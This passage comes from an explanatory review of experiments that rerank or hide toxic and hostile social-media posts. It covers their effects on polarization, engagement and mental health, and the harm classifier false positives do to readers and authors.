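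| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

With all five rankings combined, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a statistically significant but very small effect. The gap on the feeling thermometer narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, although this result on its own was not significant at the 0.05 level. For comparison, the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

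The two bridging rankings differ only in their negative weights, so comparing them should show what down-ranking adds. The version with negative weights reduced polarization significantly and the version without them did not. But the difference between the two was not significant, so down-ranking may have added nothing. If it did help, the toxicity score may not be the reason, because half of the negative weight was on fearmongering, stereotyping and the three outrage-related attributes.

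Participants normally spent about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook and 3 on X in the browsers the extension could monitor. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced time on Facebook by about 7% and increased time on X by about 16%. The change across the three platforms combined was close to zero.

Stray and colleagues report an increase of 0.32 minutes on X for all five rankings combined, but this figure is probably wrong. It matches their figure for the two bridging rankings alone to three decimal places, and the five separate results average only 0.13. The results for individual rankings are safer to use.

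User experience became significantly worse under Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, possibly more because of unwelcome additions than missing posts. The researchers suggest that these rankings may have replaced posts that people valued. That could explain the result for Challenging Stereotypes, but according to the supplement, Add News removed nothing. Diverse Approval did replace political posts, and user experience barely changed.

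### Ten comments under a news article

Saltz and colleagues studied comment sections instead of feeds. Their 460 American news readers each saw ten comments on a political opinion piece and ten on a list of New York restaurants. One group saw comments in the order shown on the Times's site. The other three groups saw the ten comments that a classifier scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. Readers looked at each set for a minute or two and rated it.

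The table shows average ratings for the politics article, with p-values for the comparison with the site's own order. The first rating uses a 1 to 5 scale and the others use 1 to 4 scales.

| Readers' rating | Site's order | Constructiveness | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new commenter would get hostile replies | 4.53 | 4.14 (p = 0.019) | 4.16 (p = 0.029) |
| Others would treat me with respect | 1.75 | 2.04 (p = 0.08) | 2.07 (p = 0.038) |
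| Informative | 2.13 | 2.69 (p < 0.001) | 2.65 (p < 0.001) |
| Trustworthy | 1.89 | 2.35 (p < 0.001) | 2.33 (p = 0.001) |
| Interesting | 2.21 | 2.63 (p = 0.027) | 2.59 (p = 0.049) |

The gains in informativeness and trustworthiness are large, at around half a standard deviation. The results for interest and respect are less certain, because the researchers tested many outcomes and some p-values just below 0.05 are likely to occur by chance. The paper's title reports a significant increase in perceived respect for both rankings, but the increase was significant only for the curiosity ranking.

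Personal stories made no significant difference on the politics article, where some readers saw them as emotional or biased. On the restaurant article, where a story about a meal tells people something about the restaurant, they raised informativeness by 0.31 points (p = 0.018). Constructiveness raised it slightly more, from 2.98 to 3.33 (p = 0.004). Curiosity lowered informativeness by 0.18 points, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.306). Readers wanted recommendations, and one complained that nobody was "really giving any information". A site that covers both politics and restaurants would probably do better with a different ranking for each.

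None of the rankings made readers significantly more likely to say they would look at comments on a similar article again. The length of the constructive comments may be one reason, since one reader found it "a little exhausting to read it all".

The experiment had many readers, but everyone in a group saw the same ten comments on each article, so one unusually good or bad comment could have affected the whole group's ratings. The ratings also can't show what readers missed, such as rude but well-argued comments, which the classifier's definition of constructiveness excludes.

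### Moving partisan hostility down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to find a narrower kind of post. The model checked each political post on X for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. If a post had at least four, a browser extension moved it down the participant's feed. In a parallel experiment, the extension added such posts to the feed instead.

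The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. In all, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it, 727 of them in the experiment that moved posts down. These are the results compared with each experiment's control group:

| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study (0 to 100) | +2.11 (p = 0.035) | −2.48 (p = 0.036) |
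| Warmth, measured in the feed | +3.24 (p = 0.002) | −2.56 (p = 0.011) |
| Anger, measured in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 (p = 0.002) | +5.13 (p = 0.013) |
| Sadness, measured in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 (p = 0.024) | +4.38 (p = 0.036) |

The two experiments had effects of similar size in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension, so most could not have adjusted their answers to please the researchers. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the study, and nobody measured how long the extra warmth lasted.

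The four-feature rule should protect good posts better than a penalty based on the highest score. If the model wrongly detected each of the eight features in 10% of harmless posts, and the errors were independent, 57% of harmless posts would have at least one false detection but only 0.5% would have four or more. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model checks the same text for all eight features. A post that quotes a politician's threat in order to condemn it could cause false detections of several features at once.

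Even a low error rate would affect many posts. The extension moved down an average of 85 posts per participant per day, with a median of 22. If one in ten of these demotions was a mistake, participants would have had an average of eight or nine harmless posts moved down every day. Piccardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model's ratings correlated strongly with people's, but they do not say how many of the demoted posts were harmless.

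The ranking had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. Participants who saw the ranking liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. Reposts were also lower, so a larger study might have detected a small loss of engagement.

### Hiding toxic posts and losing engagement

Hiding a post is a stronger intervention than moving it down. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The study had 742 participants, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a summary by one of the researchers. People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts and comments became less toxic.

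This gives platforms a financial reason to keep toxic content. A separate survey experiment suggests that toxicity makes people curious, which fits the evidence mentioned earlier that toxic Twitter conversations have larger reply trees.

Changes milder than hiding posts do not necessarily reduce engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss when they moved hostile political posts lower in the feed, and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic increased time spent on X. A platform that wants to reduce toxicity without losing users therefore has some reason to try reordering posts before hiding them.

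### Worse mental health after six weeks

In July 2026, several of the same researchers reported a more surprising result. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit with a simple rule:

hide the post if its Perspective toxicity score is above 0.33

For half of the treated participants, the extension also hid posts that scored above 0.7 for alienation, which increased the hidden share of the feed from 7.6% to 9.1%. One of the two control groups saw everything, and the other had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

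The researchers enrolled 1,394 people, some during the 2024 election campaign and some in mid-2025, and analysed the 664 who used the extension and completed the six-week survey. They measured anxiety and depression with two standard questionnaires.

| Outcome after six weeks | Effect of hiding toxic posts |
|---|---|
| Combined anxiety and depression symptoms | +0.15 standard deviations (p = 0.003) |
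| Anxiety score (0 to 21) | +0.7 points |
| Depression score (0 to 27) | +1.0 points |
| Share of people with at least moderate symptoms | +12.1 percentage points (p = 0.0006) |
| Loneliness | +0.34 standard deviations (p = 0.003) |

The effect was similar in both periods and was still visible after twelve weeks, though the estimate was less precise. More than half of the people who enrolled are missing from the analysis, but treated participants were no more likely to drop out than the others. Hiding posts at random had no detectable effect, so the harm seems to come from which posts the extension hid, not simply from a shorter feed.

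Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think toxic posts often carry social information. An angry post from a friend shows people what their friends care about, and without such posts they may feel more alone. The effect on symptoms was indeed larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal accounts. It was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit, where people tend to follow topics instead of friends.

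False positives could also be part of the explanation, though the researchers did not test this. The threshold of 0.33 is far below the 0.8 or 0.9 that sites use. The researchers interpret it as the point where a third of raters would call a post toxic, and even if that is right, most raters would not call a post just above it toxic. By the rough formula given earlier, on a site where 5% of all posts are toxic, only about 2.5% of posts with a score of 0.33 would be. Some harmless texts discussed earlier, including a woman's report of a sexual assault, scored much higher.

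The extension therefore probably hid friendly swearing, quoted abuse and accounts of painful experiences along with real hostility. Missing such posts from friends could plausibly make someone lonelier. Comparison with the random-hiding group can't rule this out, because that group lost posts at random, not the kinds that Perspective misjudges.

The larger effect among people who saw more of their friends' posts fits both explanations, since friends write hostile posts as well as affectionate insults. Researchers could separate the two by asking people whether each hidden post is toxic. They could then hide only the posts judged toxic from one group of users, and only the false positives from another.

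The Reddit results partly test the idea that false positives caused the distress. When the extension hid a Reddit comment, it also hid every reply beneath it, including harmless ones. If losing any harmless conversation caused distress, people who mainly used Reddit should have been distressed too. Apparently they were not, so if false positives are the explanation, they must matter mainly when the hidden content comes from friends.

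Not every experiment found that mental health worsened. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking had almost no effect on well-being over a longer period. It kept every post in the feed and used a much gentler penalty, but the researchers also used a different questionnaire. Piccardi and colleagues found that moving hostile posts down reduced anger and sadness, but only in the moment.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms show a warning readers can click through, let people choose their own threshold, and moderate posts from friends more lightly. These changes would reduce the damage from false positives, because a reader who opens a flagged post can see that the warning was a mistake. The researchers do not conclude that platforms should stop moderating. They measured effects on people whose feeds the extension filtered, not on the targets of abuse.

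### When the score also measures the result

In the mental-health experiment, toxic posts made up 7.75% of the posts people saw in the control groups and 0.05% in the treated groups. This difference is almost true by definition, because the extension hid posts that scored above 0.33 and the researchers then counted the remaining posts above that same threshold. Piccardi and colleagues' 91% reduction in exposure to hostile posts has the same limitation, because the language model that selected the posts also counted them.

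The earlier example of 10,000 comments, in which 475 of the 875 flags were wrong, shows how misleading such a measure can be. If the site hides all the flagged comments, the results depend on who does the counting:

| Share of visible comments that are toxic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| According to the classifier | 8.75% | 0% |
| According to people | 5.0% | 1.1% |

By the classifier's scores, the site appears to have no toxic comments left, and the 475 wrongly hidden comments are counted as part of the improvement. A classifier with more false positives would appear to have removed even more toxicity. The same problem could affect the engagement experiment's finding that people's own posts became less toxic. If a classifier measured the toxicity of those posts, people who merely swore less would seem to have become less hostile.

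Surveys of readers avoid this problem because they measure participants' feelings about the other party or symptoms of depression without using the classifier's scores. False positives still affect the results, but only by changing what participants see. Each result therefore combines the effects of reducing real hostility and of demoting or hiding some good posts, and separating the two would require human labels.

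### Authors who lose readers

None of these experiments measured what happened to people whose posts the ranking wrongly pushed down. The browser-extension experiments were poorly suited to measuring this. If two of an author's 10,000 followers took part, the author could lose at most two readers among those followers when a post was demoted. If the platform used the same ranking for everyone and the post lost 30% of its audience, the author would lose 3,000 readers.

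Ranking by these scores can benefit readers on average while seriously harming some authors. The benefit in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was small and spread over everyone in the group. False positives would repeatedly harm the same people, such as those who mention being gay, write in African American English or swear when they are pleased. Stray and colleagues compared effects on readers by race, sex and party, but did not compare effects on authors.

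Writers would also change what they post if a platform made such a ranking permanent. Stray and colleagues expect politicians, journalists and other prominent users to write more constructively, which would add to the benefit. That depends on the classifier scoring comments accurately. Writers who learned that naming their identity reduced their audience might stop mentioning it.

Researchers could estimate the losses from the 196 million items that Stray and colleagues recorded participants seeing. They could run the blind audit suggested earlier on a sample of the posts that the "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranker moved down furthest. Scoring the same sample on the profanity, sexually explicit and flirtation attributes would let them estimate how many more good posts those attributes would have pushed down.
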